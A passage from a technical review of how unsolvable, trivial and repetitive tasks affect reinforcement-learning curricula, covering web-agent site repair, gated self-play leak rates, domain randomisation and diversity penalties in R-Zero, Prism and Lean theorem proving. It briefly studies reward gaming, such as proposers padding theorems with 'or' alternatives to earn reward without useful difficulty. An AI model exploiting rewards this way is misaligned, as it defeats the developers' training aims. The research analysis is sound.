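To find such problems, Zhang and colleagues search for a sequence of actions that completes each task within a fixed number of steps. Their system also checks for broken links, invalid values and contradictions between pages. It then repairs the site instead of discarding it, and rechecks the affected parts. The share of tasks that could be completed rose from 48.6% to 90.7% within three rounds and ended at 94.8%.

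The repair process uses the same search that produces this figure, so the researchers also ran a separately written search on 720 tasks and found that 92.9% could be completed. When they replayed a sample of 240 by hand, 91.7% could be completed.

Simple rules, such as checking that every link leads somewhere, raised the share only to 53.2%. Most of the improvement came from checks by language models, which slowed the full process to about 18 minutes per website.

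Impossible tasks can do more harm here than in the small programming language. The agent's training compares each result with a value network's prediction. If an impossible task looks like an ordinary one, the prediction is too high, so even correct actions seem worse than expected and training discourages them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by putting individual defects back into repaired sites. The defects that made tasks impossible did the most damage to learning, although they were less common than wrong or placeholder content.

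They then tested agents on three outside benchmarks without further training. The table gives success rates, with margins of error of about three points.

| Training | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original websites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired websites, reward only for finishing | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired websites, reward for progress too | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

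Repairing the websites seems to have clearly improved results on WebShop and MiniWoB++, but the gain on WebArena is within the margin of error. Adding a reward for progress improved results further on all three.

A further test on generated websites compares the effects of data and reward more directly. The full method succeeded on 58.7% of tasks. The rate fell to 38.5% without the check for impossible tasks and to 42.6% without the progress reward. The check mattered slightly more than the reward, but the reward mattered far more here than in the gated Python runs.

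### Requiring tasks to become harder

A valid task can still teach nothing because it is trivial. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) screens for both trivial and impossible environments with a single test. In its system, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes reasoning puzzles as Python programs. Each program can generate many instances at five levels of difficulty and includes code that checks the answers.

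A language model first reviews the code and the questions, and sends faulty environments back for one revision. The same model that wrote the environments then attempts the puzzles at all five difficulty levels. He et al. keep an environment only if a statistical test at the 5% level shows that the success rate falls as the difficulty rises. This removes trivial environments, where the model succeeds almost every time at every level, and impossible ones, where the model never succeeds.

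The test takes little compute and needs no human-written solution, but it can reject useful environments. A puzzle that the model solves half the time at every level fails the test, even though it has the highest possible learnability. A solvable puzzle also fails if it is too hard for the model that wrote it.

Of roughly 800 generated environments (eight for each of around 100 topics), 418 passed the filter. Training on these raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 65.9% to 75.2% on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and from 82.3% to 91.4% on school mathematics problems. It is unknown how much of this gain came from the filter, because He and colleagues did not train a model on the rejected environments.

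They measured the effect of unreliable answers. When a language model provided the reference answers by solving the puzzles in words, the trained model scored 68.8% on Big-Bench Hard, compared with 75.2% when code checked the answers. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, the two methods did about equally well.

### Discarding tasks solved never or always

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* describes a system with two successive filters. Its tasks are planning problems, such as choosing delivery routes to maximise profit within a budget. The proposer writes each problem as a story, a set of equations and a program. Optimisation software then tries to solve the equations. If they contradict each other or allow unlimited profit, the problem is invalid and the proposer gets no reward.

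The solver receives only the story. The second gate discards problems that the solver gets right in none or all of eight attempts. This roughly approximates selecting by learnability. A problem with a true success rate of 50% passes more than 99% of the time, compared with about 83% for one at 20% or 80% and about 34% for one at 5% or 95%. The system also limits how many problems with the same structure it stores.

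After 15 rounds, the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model across six benchmarks had risen from 56.2% to 81.6%. As with *RESYN*, there is no comparison with training without the discard rule, so the rule's contribution is unknown. It may be small, because the training algorithm already ignores groups of attempts with identical rewards. The rule does reduce the solver's training time by removing many of these groups.

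The experiments show how much rewards can matter behind a gate. The standard solver reward gives partial credit, for example for equations that have the correct form but lead to the wrong result. Replacing it with a pass-or-fail reward cut the average from 81.6% to 68.0%, and doing the same to the proposer's reward cut it to 76.7%. Neither change caused training to fail, which fits the claim that gates provide stability. But the claim that what enters the data matters more than the reward is harder to defend when a gate has already removed the broken tasks and the aim is to learn as much as possible.

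### Running out of tasks that pass

A gate only removes tasks, so training depends on the proposer continuing to supply good ones. Some systems use rejections to train the proposer. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), the proposer receives a fixed penalty for each rejected problem, and rejections became less common during training. The most common fault was output in the wrong format, followed by programs that ran too long and problems with too few test cases. A proposer can learn to avoid these faults without writing more useful problems.

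A filter can also be too strict for a weak model. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) uses a filter that checks the steps of a solution before the model trains on it. This can discard too much in early rounds, when the model produces few correct solutions. But the model's outputs lost more variety without a filter. Self-BLEU, which measures how similar the outputs are to each other, rose from 0.32 to 0.64 without any check, but only to about 0.40 when the system checked final answers.

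Pu and colleagues found the clearest limit of filtering when their strict gate admitted only about 0.7% of the proposer's tasks to the pool late in training. The proposer wrote 128 tasks per step, so on average the gate admitted fewer than one each time, while the solver trained on eight.

With both roles grounded, the model learned quickly for the first 160 steps, while new problems were still arriving. It then improved more slowly by practising on stored problems, and stopped improving at about step 440. Loosening the gate did not help. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage of new problems to the proposer's difficulty in finding ones at the right level for the solver, not to the check for valid programs. They suggest periodically adding tasks from outside the loop.

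## How many unsolvable environments should training tolerate?

At its usual setting, DORAEMON widens its range of simulated robots until only about half of the training runs succeed, without checking whether the failed runs could have succeeded. In self-play, Pu and colleagues used a strict gate that rejects every program without a definite output. DORAEMON did worse when its designers made it stricter, but Pu and colleagues got worse results when they loosened their gate, so the two findings seem to conflict on how strict to be.

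### The case for a loose floor

Tiboni and colleagues compared success floors of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 on the hopper, the two-legged walker and the half-cheetah. The success rate in training stayed close to the chosen floor, so the comparison tests how much failure to allow. A floor of 0.5 gave the best results over the full range of settings. With a floor of 0.9, the training distribution widened less, and the policies probably overfitted to their training settings.

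This supports tolerating failed runs, but not necessarily unsolvable environments, because runs also fail in environments that are hard but solvable. Nobody knows how many of the failures were of each kind. The lowest floor tested was 0.5, so a lower one might have done better.

Tolerating unsolvable environments may have hurt performance later in training. Tiboni and colleagues suspect that harder or impossible settings destabilised training and caused the decline on the walker and the swimmer. They did not test this explanation, and forgetting during a fallback could cause the same decline. The box-pushing arm's success rate in simulation similarly fell sharply as the training distribution approached uniform, and its best policy came from an intermediate distribution. The final results use the best policy from each run, so they do not show the decline. An engineer who kept the last policy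 would lose more performance from a low floor on the success rate than those results suggest.

### The case for a strict gate

Pu and colleagues tested tolerance directly by letting programs that failed the check through their gate with a fixed probability, the leak rate. Valid programs always passed. The team trained models at seven leak rates from 0 to 1.

The first effect appeared at a leak rate of 0.05, where the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate output-prediction problems hardly changed there, falling from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 0.20 but fell to 0.004 at 0.40. A broader average, which included easier problems and other kinds of task, was still 0.329 at 0.40, slightly above its starting value, so anyone tracking only that average would have missed the failure.

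Another model trained behind a strict gate for 150 steps and then continued with a leak rate of 0.05. Its accuracy stayed close to the strictly gated model's until step 400, but by step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686. A model with the same leak rate from the start ended at 0.668, and it is hard to see why 150 steps of strict gating would make the leak more harmful. One of these two results may be largely due to chance, so the late loosening is weaker evidence than the sweep.

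The leak rate is also not the share of bad tasks in the training pool. If a share b of the proposer's tasks fail the check and the leak rate is ε, the share of bad tasks among those admitted is

bε / (bε + 1 − b).

When half of the proposer's tasks are bad, 17% of the tasks that reach training are bad at a leak rate of 0.20, and 29% at 0.40. When nine in ten of the proposer's tasks are bad, these shares rise to 64% and 78%. The proposer's share of bad tasks, b, can also rise as it changes during training. So although the sweep shows that a leak can ruin training, it does not give a safe percentage of bad tasks for other systems.

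Work on fixed sets of tasks found that training tolerates many more errors. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a checker with up to 15% wrong labels gave most of the benefit of a perfect one. They also cite a proof that learning still works as long as the checker accepts correct items more often than incorrect ones. Their leaky gate met that condition at every leak rate below 1, yet accuracy collapsed at a leak rate of 0.40. They attribute the collapse to a feedback loop in which bad tasks change the proposer, which then writes more bad tasks.

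Feedback may well matter, but a simpler difference is that the cited work concerns imperfect checks on the solver's answers. In the sweep, the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with itself, so nothing checked its answers. Pu and colleagues did not run the sweep with a solver graded against the interpreter's output. Such a solver might have tolerated a larger leak.

### Wrong rewards and wasted attempts

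The reward that an unsolvable environment gives helps reconcile the two sets of results. A hopper with an impossible torso falls over whatever it does, and the simulator correctly records a low return, so the policy loses some practice time. A program that prints a random digit can reward a lucky guess, which teaches the policy something false.

If impossible environments do no harm beyond wasting attempts, and they make up a share u of all environments, the policy needs 1/(1 − u) times as many attempts to get the same amount of useful practice. That is 11% more when a tenth are impossible, twice as many when half are, and five times as many when 80% are. With a success floor of 0.5, impossible environments cannot make up more than half of the training runs, so the policy needs at most twice as many attempts.

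Results from the gate experiment's small programming language, where every valid expression has one right answer, give some support for this account. Without a gate, only the solvers rewarded for agreement got worse. The support is limited because the gate would have rejected any expression that failed on even one of its test inputs, so many of the extra tasks may have been solvable. For example, an expression that divides by x fails when x is 0 but has a right answer when x is 3.

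### What impossible tasks cost a simulated walker

An older benchmark, *TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas and colleagues, 2021), allows a stricter test of whether impossible tasks only waste attempts. It compares methods for choosing training tasks. In its simplest environment, a two-legged walker crosses a track with stumps, and each task sets the height and spacing of the stumps. Heights originally ran from 0 to 3. Raising the maximum to 9 made almost 80% of the tasks impossible. Another version lowered the minimum to −3 and treated negative heights as zero, which made half of the tasks trivial. Every version used the same 100 test tasks from the original range, and each result is an average over 32 runs.

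| Method | Mostly impossible | Half trivial |
|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| ALP-GMM | 43.5% | 43.0% |
| Automatic domain randomisation, random starting task | 7.8% | 22.2% |
| Automatic domain randomisation, easy starting task | 45.3% | 32.5% |

The table shows the share of test tasks mastered. ALP-GMM favours tasks where the walker's return is changing fastest, so it tends to avoid both impossible and trivial tasks. It needs no labels, and it recovered most of the drop from 52.1%, the best result on the original range. A training range full of impossible tasks is much less of a problem if the method for choosing tasks can learn to avoid them.

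Random sampling did equally badly in both versions, even though it drew from the original range half the time in the trivial version and only a third of the time in the impossible one. A trivial task may use more of the budget than an impossible one, because the budget counted simulation steps and a walker that falls ends its attempt early, while one on a flat track keeps walking.

In another experiment, Romac and colleagues trained a walker on random tasks from the original range but erased everything it had learned after 7 million steps and again after 14 million. It mastered 27.8% of the test tasks, despite having trained for only 6 million steps since the last reset. In the mostly impossible version, the walker trained for 20 million steps without a reset but mastered only 18.0%. This suggests that the impossible tasks did more than waste time, because a third of the walker's tasks still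 came from the original range, which would amount to about 6.7 million steps if all attempts took equally long.

Impossible tasks therefore seem to have hurt this walker's training more than their share of the draws would suggest. They may have interfered with what it learned from other tasks, or they may have taken up a larger share of the steps than of the draws, since a walker stuck in front of a tall stump can stay there until the attempt times out. The published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

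The same benchmark shows that avoiding impossible environments can go too far. Romac and colleagues shuffled the original range so that easy and hard tasks lay side by side. Automatic domain randomisation then mastered only 17% of the test tasks, even with information about where to start, compared with 30.3% for random sampling. They explain that a pocket of very hard or impossible tasks can stop the range from growing, so the method never reaches the solvable tasks on the other side, whereas random sampling does.

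### Learning to give up

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a correctly recorded failure. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, using a small grid called Lava World. The agent stands on a platform surrounded by lava and has to find a goal it cannot see. It loses 1 point for each step until it reaches the goal, for up to 20 steps. If it steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the attempt ends. The goal can be in the lava, which makes success impossible.

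Suppose a search of the platform finds a reachable goal after five steps on average. If a share u of the goals is in lava, searching costs an average of

5(1 − u) + 20u = 5 + 15u points.

Jumping straight into the lava always carries a penalty of 15, so searching is better only while fewer than two-thirds of the goals are in lava. (The five steps are an assumption, but the scores come from the experiment.) When Lanier and colleagues placed goals at random, most landed in lava, and the agent learned to jump even in environments it could have solved, although every reward was accurate.

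This requires that giving up be better than trying in the impossible environments, and that the agent be unable to tell which kind of environment it is in. If it could see the goal, it could jump when the goal was in lava and walk to it otherwise. LSDR and DORAEMON partly avoid the problem because their policies either receive the simulator's parameters or can infer something about them. The web-browsing agents of Zhang and colleagues lacked this information, since their impossible tasks looked like ordinary ones.

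Lava World also shows that rewarding a designer for regret can encourage unsolvable environments. A sealed maze has zero regret because every policy earns the same score there. With a lava goal, however, the best possible score is −15, from jumping at once, while an agent that searches for all 20 steps scores −20. The resulting regret of 5 gives the designer some reason to create goals that no agent can reach. Lanier and colleagues found that their regret designer did create some lava goals, although most of its goals were reachable.

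One remedy is to keep the adversary that looks for the hardest environments but give it a large fixed penalty for any infeasible one. An environment is feasible if some policy can reach a return of at least λ there, where the engineer chooses λ. In Lava World, the agent trained this way had the best worst-case score across the reachable goals.

They also tested the half-cheetah, the hopper and the two-legged walker, with an adversary that controlled the pattern of random pushes on the robot's torso. Without the penalty, the adversary chose pushes so strong that the robots failed to learn. Robots trained with the penalty did well in their worst feasible conditions at all three values of λ tested for each robot. The penalty was not always necessary at the highest λ, where uniform randomisation also did well on the hopper, and regret also did well on the hopper and the half-cheetah.

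It is hard to find out which environments are feasible. Lanier and colleagues trained a separate policy for every environment the adversary proposed. To check their results, they also trained seven policies at each point on an 11-by-11 grid of push patterns, or 847 policies per robot. Few engineers would have enough compute to do this for a robot with 17 varied parameters.

### What a never-solved rule throws away

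The cheap alternative is to treat an environment as unsolvable if the policy has never solved it, as *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* does. The risk is discarding tasks that are hard but solvable. If the policy succeeds with probability r on each attempt, it fails all of n independent attempts with probability (1 − r)ⁿ:

| Chance of success per attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
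|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 17% | 3% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 20 | 66% | 44% | 4% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 85% | 53% | 8% |

If a model solves a task in a fraction r of its attempts, keeping the chance of wrongly judging that task unsolvable below 5% takes about 3/r attempts. That means 59 attempts for a task solved once in 20 tries on average, and 299 for one solved once in 100.

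The share of discarded tasks that are solvable also depends on how common each kind of task is, which the table doesn't show. Suppose 10% of tasks are impossible, 30% are solved in 5% of attempts, and the rest are solved in half of attempts. After eight attempts, the rule discards about 30% of all tasks, and two-thirds of those are solvable. After 64 attempts, it discards about 11%, and a tenth of those are solvable.

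Allowing eight times as many attempts need not take eight times as much compute, because testing can stop at the first success. A task with a 5% chance of success per attempt would take about 19 attempts on average, even with a limit of 64. Only tasks that are never solved use all 64.

Retesting unsolved tasks also helps. Under group relative policy optimisation, discarding a never-solved task does no immediate harm, but the model loses useful practice if training on other tasks later makes the discarded one solvable. If that training raises the success rate from one in 20 to one in five, a second round of eight attempts would fail to solve the task only 17% of the time.

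A gate that checks whether a program has a definite output can reject broken tasks without discarding many hard ones, because the check doesn't depend on the solver's ability. Many environments have no such check, which makes it difficult to tell whether a task that repeatedly goes unsolved is broken or too hard for the solver.

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a system that uses a language model to write simulated apps, each with a database and tools for an agent to use. Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 3,315 tasks in 526 of these apps. During training, the 4-billion-parameter model never solved 27.1% of the tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model 23.7%, and the 14-billion-parameter model 28.2%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are challenging.

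Some of the never-solved tasks were probably broken. When two language models inspected 100 of the apps, one judged that bugs blocked 14.0% of the tasks and the other 11.5%. If the training tasks were similar, bugs could account for roughly half of the never-solved ones. The bug rate can't simply be subtracted from the never-solved rate, because the inspection covered a different sample and the judges may have made mistakes.

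The models also had few chances to succeed. Each training step used 64 tasks with 16 attempts at each, so 96 steps would give an average of about 30 attempts per task. The largest model trained for only 32 steps, enough for at most 2,048 tasks, so its never-solved share of 28.2% must refer only to tasks it tried. If it had a one-in-20 chance of solving a task on each attempt, it would fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time. The never-solved share therefore includes broken tasks, tasks beyond the model's ability and tasks where it was unlucky, and a rule that discarded all of them would lose some of the most useful practice.

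Training with blocked tasks included still raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on BFCLv3, a test of tool use, from 53.8 to 65.9. But Wang and colleagues warn that blocked tasks give the agent wrong negative signals, and partial credit could add misleading positive ones. Their system gives a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0.1 for a partly completed one. If one attempt out of 16 earns 0.1 and the rest earn nothing, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives that attempt a score of about +3.9, the same as a lone complete success would get. The model would therefore learn as strongly from a lone partial success on a blocked task as from a lone full solution on another task. This would be harmful if the judge gave the partial credit by mistake, though useful if the progress was real.

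### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies varied the share of unsolvable environments while holding everything else fixed. Mazes would suit this experiment because a path-finding program can determine exactly which ones are solvable. Researchers could train policies with 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% unsolvable mazes, then test every policy on the same set of solvable mazes.

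Each share of sealed mazes needs to be tested under two training budgets. The first gives every policy the same total number of simulation steps. The second gives every policy the same number of steps in solvable mazes and adds the steps in sealed mazes on top. If sealed mazes only use up training steps, all policies trained under the second budget should perform equally well. If performance still falls as the share rises, sealed mazes do further harm, as the stump results suggest they might.

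The researchers should then vary the reward in the sealed mazes. In one version the agent would always earn nothing, and in another it would sometimes be rewarded by mistake, as the solver can be when it guesses a random digit. In a third, the agent would lose reward for every step, so that giving up early is the better choice, and the researchers would compare agents that can see the seal with agents that can't.

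For language models, the most useful next step is to repeat the leak sweep in both Python and the small language, with a solver graded against the interpreter. Each leak rate needs several runs, a record of how many bad tasks enter the pool, and a comparison between a fixed set of tasks and a proposer that keeps learning. If false rewards are the main danger, the solver in the small language should still learn, though more slowly, even with a large leak, while the one in Python should fail once enough random programs get through. If both fail only when the proposer keeps learning, feedback is the larger problem, and even tasks that never give a false reward would need a strict gate.

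## Are solvable tasks enough without broad coverage?

The tasks in a curriculum could be a thousand versions of one problem, even if every task is solvable and the solver succeeds on about half of its attempts at each one. They would all pass a gate and have the highest possible learnability. Pu and colleagues concluded that a strict gate is enough to keep self-play stable, but stable training can still stop producing gains. In the best-documented case, a system's early gains disappeared within five rounds.

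### How R-Zero's gains faded

R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a proposer and a solver from one starting model, with no human-written problems and no program to check the answers. The two take turns, so one trains while the other stays fixed. The solver answers each new question several times, and a is the share of answers that match the most common one. The proposer's reward is

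min(a, 1 − a) − λ · (questions in the same cluster / questions in the batch).

The agreement term peaks at 0.5, when half of the answers match. For the repetition term, the program clusters similarly worded questions in the current batch using BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences. In a batch of 100, a question unlike any other loses 0.01λ, and each of twenty near-copies loses 0.2λ.

This penalty discourages narrowing. If the proposer writes questions of type c with probability q(c), the expected penalty for a question of that type is about λ · q(c). The average penalty is then about λ Σ q(c)², which is smallest when all types are equally common. Unlike an expected score, this sum is not linear in q, so the best distribution can include more than one type. But the types here are kinds of wording, and the count restarts with each batch.

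Li, He and colleagues followed R-Zero for five rounds in *R-Diverse* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). A 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. An 8-billion-parameter model lost much less, rising from 49.2 to a peak of 54.7 and then falling to 53.1.

In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) report that a score for the variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. The score later recovered, but only as the questions became far longer, and longer questions contain more distinct word pairs whatever they are about. The questions also became harder, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to their length rather than to deeper reasoning.

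### New wording, same problem

Li and colleagues call the underlying failure "Diversity Illusion". R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training, but two other kinds of repetition rose. New questions increasingly resembled those from earlier rounds, and questions within a round increasingly called for the same solution.

The penalty applies only within a batch, so a proposer could write the same 100 distinct questions in every batch and always receive the minimum penalty. To measure this repetition, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each new question was equivalent to any of its three closest predecessors. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84%.

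That figure is weaker evidence of collapse than it looks. A proposer that drew from a fixed, wide prior would also repeat the same kinds of problem every round. And as the store of earlier questions grows, a match becomes more likely even if the proposer never changes.

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) gives a measurement without this problem. Mishra grouped about 12,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, into 128 clusters by meaning, then assigned each generated question to the nearest cluster. The starting model's questions fell into 89 clusters. After R-Zero's self-play training, the proposer's questions fell into only 65, and one cluster held 951 of them, nearly 50 times the average. Almost all of those 951 asked for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

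BLEU also fails to detect that two problems are similar when they differ only in their story. A question about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about vehicles and wheels, but both reduce to the same pair of equations. Li and colleagues therefore compare solutions. A language model turns each question into a short Python function with generic variable names, and a second model converts the function into a vector. Two questions count as similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction.

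*R-Diverse* adds a memory of earlier questions, so that the proposer also pays for repeating itself across rounds. The extra penalty is

½ · max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, average similarity − 0.25),

where both similarities are to the questions in memory. A question with a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 loses 0.25, half of the most it could earn for difficulty. The solver also rehearses old questions, which make up 30% of its training data.

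With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for all five rounds and reached 52.6, and the larger model reached 56.5. The smaller model's score fell to 49.6 without the memory and the rehearsal that depends on it, and to 50.5 when similarity was measured by wording. The questions stayed at a suitable difficulty, since each round's solver got roughly half of the next round's questions right.

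Lost breadth may still not fully explain R-Zero's decline. *Questioning the Questions* found that most of R-Zero's questions were invalid by the fifth round, and the solver was learning from unchecked majority answers. *R-Diverse* also uses majority answers, so its steadier progress suggests that narrowing did some of the damage. But a penalty for repetition could also stop a faulty template from spreading, in which case some of the benefit would come from better questions rather than greater breadth. Separating the two effects requires a domain where a program checks every answer.

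### Correct proofs of useless theorems

Formal mathematics is such a domain. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the compiler accepts a proof only if every step is valid. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, by Bailey, Wen and colleagues (April 2026), reports unusually long self-play runs in Lean. The runs used 3,323 target theorems and a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in Lean.

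Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, gives copies of this model three roles. For each target that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes one simpler, related theorem. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem. A guide, which does not train during self-play, scores each new theorem from 0 to 8:

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5 and complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has premises it doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. The score is set to zero if complexity is 3 or 4 or if the total is negative. The proposer's reward is this score times 1 − r, where r is the solver's success rate. The proposer gets no reward for theorems that the solver never proves or for the easiest 30% of the batch.

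Suppose the solver proves a new theorem once in eight attempts. If the theorem's relevance is 4, its complexity 1 and its redundancy 0, the guide's score is 6 and the reward is 0.875 × 6 = 5.25. If the proposer places the same claim among several unrelated alternatives, the complexity rises to 3 and the reward falls to zero, even if the difficulty suits the solver.

Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the method:

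| Version | Result on the target theorems |
|---|---|
| Full method | Levels off at an estimated 67.1% solved |
| No guide | Levels off at an estimated 65.5% solved |
| Frozen proposer, no guide | Worse than with a trained proposer, better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| No target in the prompt, no guide | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

Without the guide, the share of the proposer's theorems whose conclusion was a list of alternatives joined by "or" rose above 80% after about 4 million generated outputs, compared with less than 10% among the targets. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the targets' average length. Given one target about the sides of a triangle, the guided proposer wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, a natural step in a proof by cases, while the unguided proposer wrote a convoluted string of alternatives.

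A likely reason is that "A or B or C" is true whenever any one part is true. Adding parts can make a theorem more confusing without making it unprovable, so the proposer can lower the success rate while keeping it above zero. The unguided proposer produced far more solvable theorems than the guided one, but its theorems helped less.

Earlier theorem provers showed similar drift. Chen and Li (2026) note in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that STP needed hand-written filters to remove inelegant theorems, and that Minimo produced longer conjectures instead of the deeper ones its designers wanted.

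The drift had only a modest effect, however. The gap between 67.1% and 65.5% is about 53 theorems. Both figures come from curves fitted to the training record, and refitting the full method's curve to random halves of its data moved the estimate by about 1.1 points. The unguided version solved fewer theorems at every stage, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Including the target in the prompt mattered much more than the guide. A proposer that was asked only for an interesting theorem wrote plenty of hard, provable ones, but they didn't help the solver prove more targets. The prompt also fixes part of the training distribution, because the proposer must write one theorem for every unsolved target. It can still write poor theorems for some targets, but it can't fill the batch with theorems for only a few.

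The solver's outputs can also narrow. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a method that compares attempts within a group, its outputs became almost deterministic, and it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward for such theorems, so it stopped learning, and self-play gave almost no improvement over ordinary training.

### Did the gate experiment show otherwise?

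The results from Lean and the gate experiment are compatible because the two studies use "collapse" for different events. In the gate experiment, it meant the solver's accuracy dropped almost to zero. In the Lean runs, the proposer's theorems degenerated while the solver kept proving new targets, but more slowly. A gate can prevent the drop in accuracy and still admit all of the degenerate theorems.

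The runs also differed in length. Pu and colleagues tracked their models for about 500 steps, with eight tasks per step and 16 answers per task, so a solver trained on about 64,000 answers. The Lean proposer's drift became marked only after millions of outputs. This comparison is rough because the 64,000 leaves out the attempts used to score the proposer. Still, even a perfect gate could look sufficient in a run that ended before the drift became marked.

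So a strict gate seems enough to keep a solver from losing what it knows, at least in the settings tested, but it has not kept the supply of tasks useful. The gated proposer in Pu and colleagues' own experiment was already running short of new tasks. In response, several groups have given the proposer a reference for measuring the breadth of its tasks.

### Prism's map of mathematics

Mishra's method, Prism, uses the 128 clusters for training as well as measurement. It counts how often the proposer has recently visited each cluster and carries the counts from one round to the next. The reward for a question is

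d · (1 + λ · exp(−n/n̄)),

where n is the count for the question's cluster, n̄ is the average count and λ is 5. The difficulty score d is 1 − |a − 0.75|/0.4 if the solver's agreement a lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and zero otherwise.

At the ideal agreement of 0.75, a question scores 2.84 if its cluster has the average count, almost 6 if its cluster is neglected, and about 1 if its cluster has ten times the average count. Because the bonus multiplies d, a rare but unsolvable question still scores 0.

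The reward did broaden the questions:

| Proposer | Clusters in use, out of 128 | Questions in the ten largest clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 89 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 79.5% |
| Prism | 107 | 42.4% |

Because the reward and the measurement use the same clusters, some improvement was almost guaranteed. Mishra acknowledges this and suggests checking the result with a different model of meaning.

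The evidence that breadth made the solver better is weaker. Prism beat R-Zero on all seven mathematics benchmarks, including by 4.0 points on AMC (school competition problems) and 3.7 on Minerva (undergraduate problems). Mishra describes the R-Zero scores as coming from a new run under identical conditions, but five of the seven match the scores in *R-Diverse* to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely in a new run.

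A smaller test on MATH-500 added the parts of Prism to R-Zero one at a time. R-Zero alone scored 79.6%. Adding the coverage reward gave 80.5%, and also restarting the proposer from the latest solver in each round gave 81.0%. The benchmark has 500 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and none of these gains is distinguishable from chance. The weight λ matters at least as much, since Prism scored below R-Zero with λ at 1 and at 8.

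### What counts as broad

Prism's clusters play the part that the wide prior p(z) plays for a robot simulator. Other systems use a different reference:

| Method | Reference for breadth | How it affects the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Other questions in the batch | Penalty for similar wording |
| R-Diverse | Current and earlier questions | Penalty for similar solutions |
| Prism | 128 clusters of MATH problems | Bonus for neglected clusters |
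| R-Few | About 2,300 or 11,600 human examples | Up to five examples in the prompt |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Unsolved target theorems | One new theorem per target, scored by the guide |
| CompassPlay | 32 MATH problems, or the proof of a seed theorem | Reward for a similar effect on the solver |

R-Few is Yu and colleagues' extension of R-Zero. They sampled 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web, and showed the proposer between zero and five of the sampled questions each time it wrote a new one. Variety and question length stayed steady, unlike in R-Zero. With the 5% sample, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 across nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 56.0 for a model trained on the full collection. The solver also trained on the WebInstruct questions, so the gain over R-Zero can't all be credited to better coverage.

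*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a task for moving the solver in a useful direction. Training on any task changes the solver's weights in some direction, given by the gradient g. The reward is

cos(g_task, g_reference),

which is 1 if practising the task would push the weights the same way as practising the reference problems, and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. Two tasks that the solver gets right equally often can therefore earn very different rewards.

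In tests on coding tasks, the reference was the average gradient over 32 MATH problems that the proposer never saw. Averaged over three runs, accuracy was 58.4% on coding benchmarks, up from 56.9% with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, and 50.4% on mathematics, up from 47.7%. The mathematics scores varied between runs by about as much as they improved, so the coding result is more reliable.

An average gradient gives the proposer a direction but does not reward variety, because the expected reward is still linear in q. Suppose half of the reference problems push the weights north and half push them east, so the average points north-east. A curriculum with equal numbers of north and east tasks gets an average reward of 0.71, while one made entirely of north-east tasks gets 1, even if they are all the same task.

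### Which of these are divergence penalties?

A divergence penalty compares the whole training distribution with a reference distribution. The human examples in R-Few's prompt are not a penalty. Yu and colleagues describe a term for similarity to the human data, but their published reward formula doesn't include it. The guide and *CompassPlay* score individual tasks. The memory in *R-Diverse* steers the proposer away from tasks it has already generated, but doesn't specify a distribution it should approach.

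R-Zero and Prism come closer. If R-Zero's clusters were fixed, its Σ q(c)² would differ only by constants from the chi-squared divergence between q and a uniform distribution, but R-Zero makes new clusters for every batch. Prism's ratio n/n̄ estimates q(c)/p(c), where p gives each cluster the same probability. A KL penalty also depends on this ratio.

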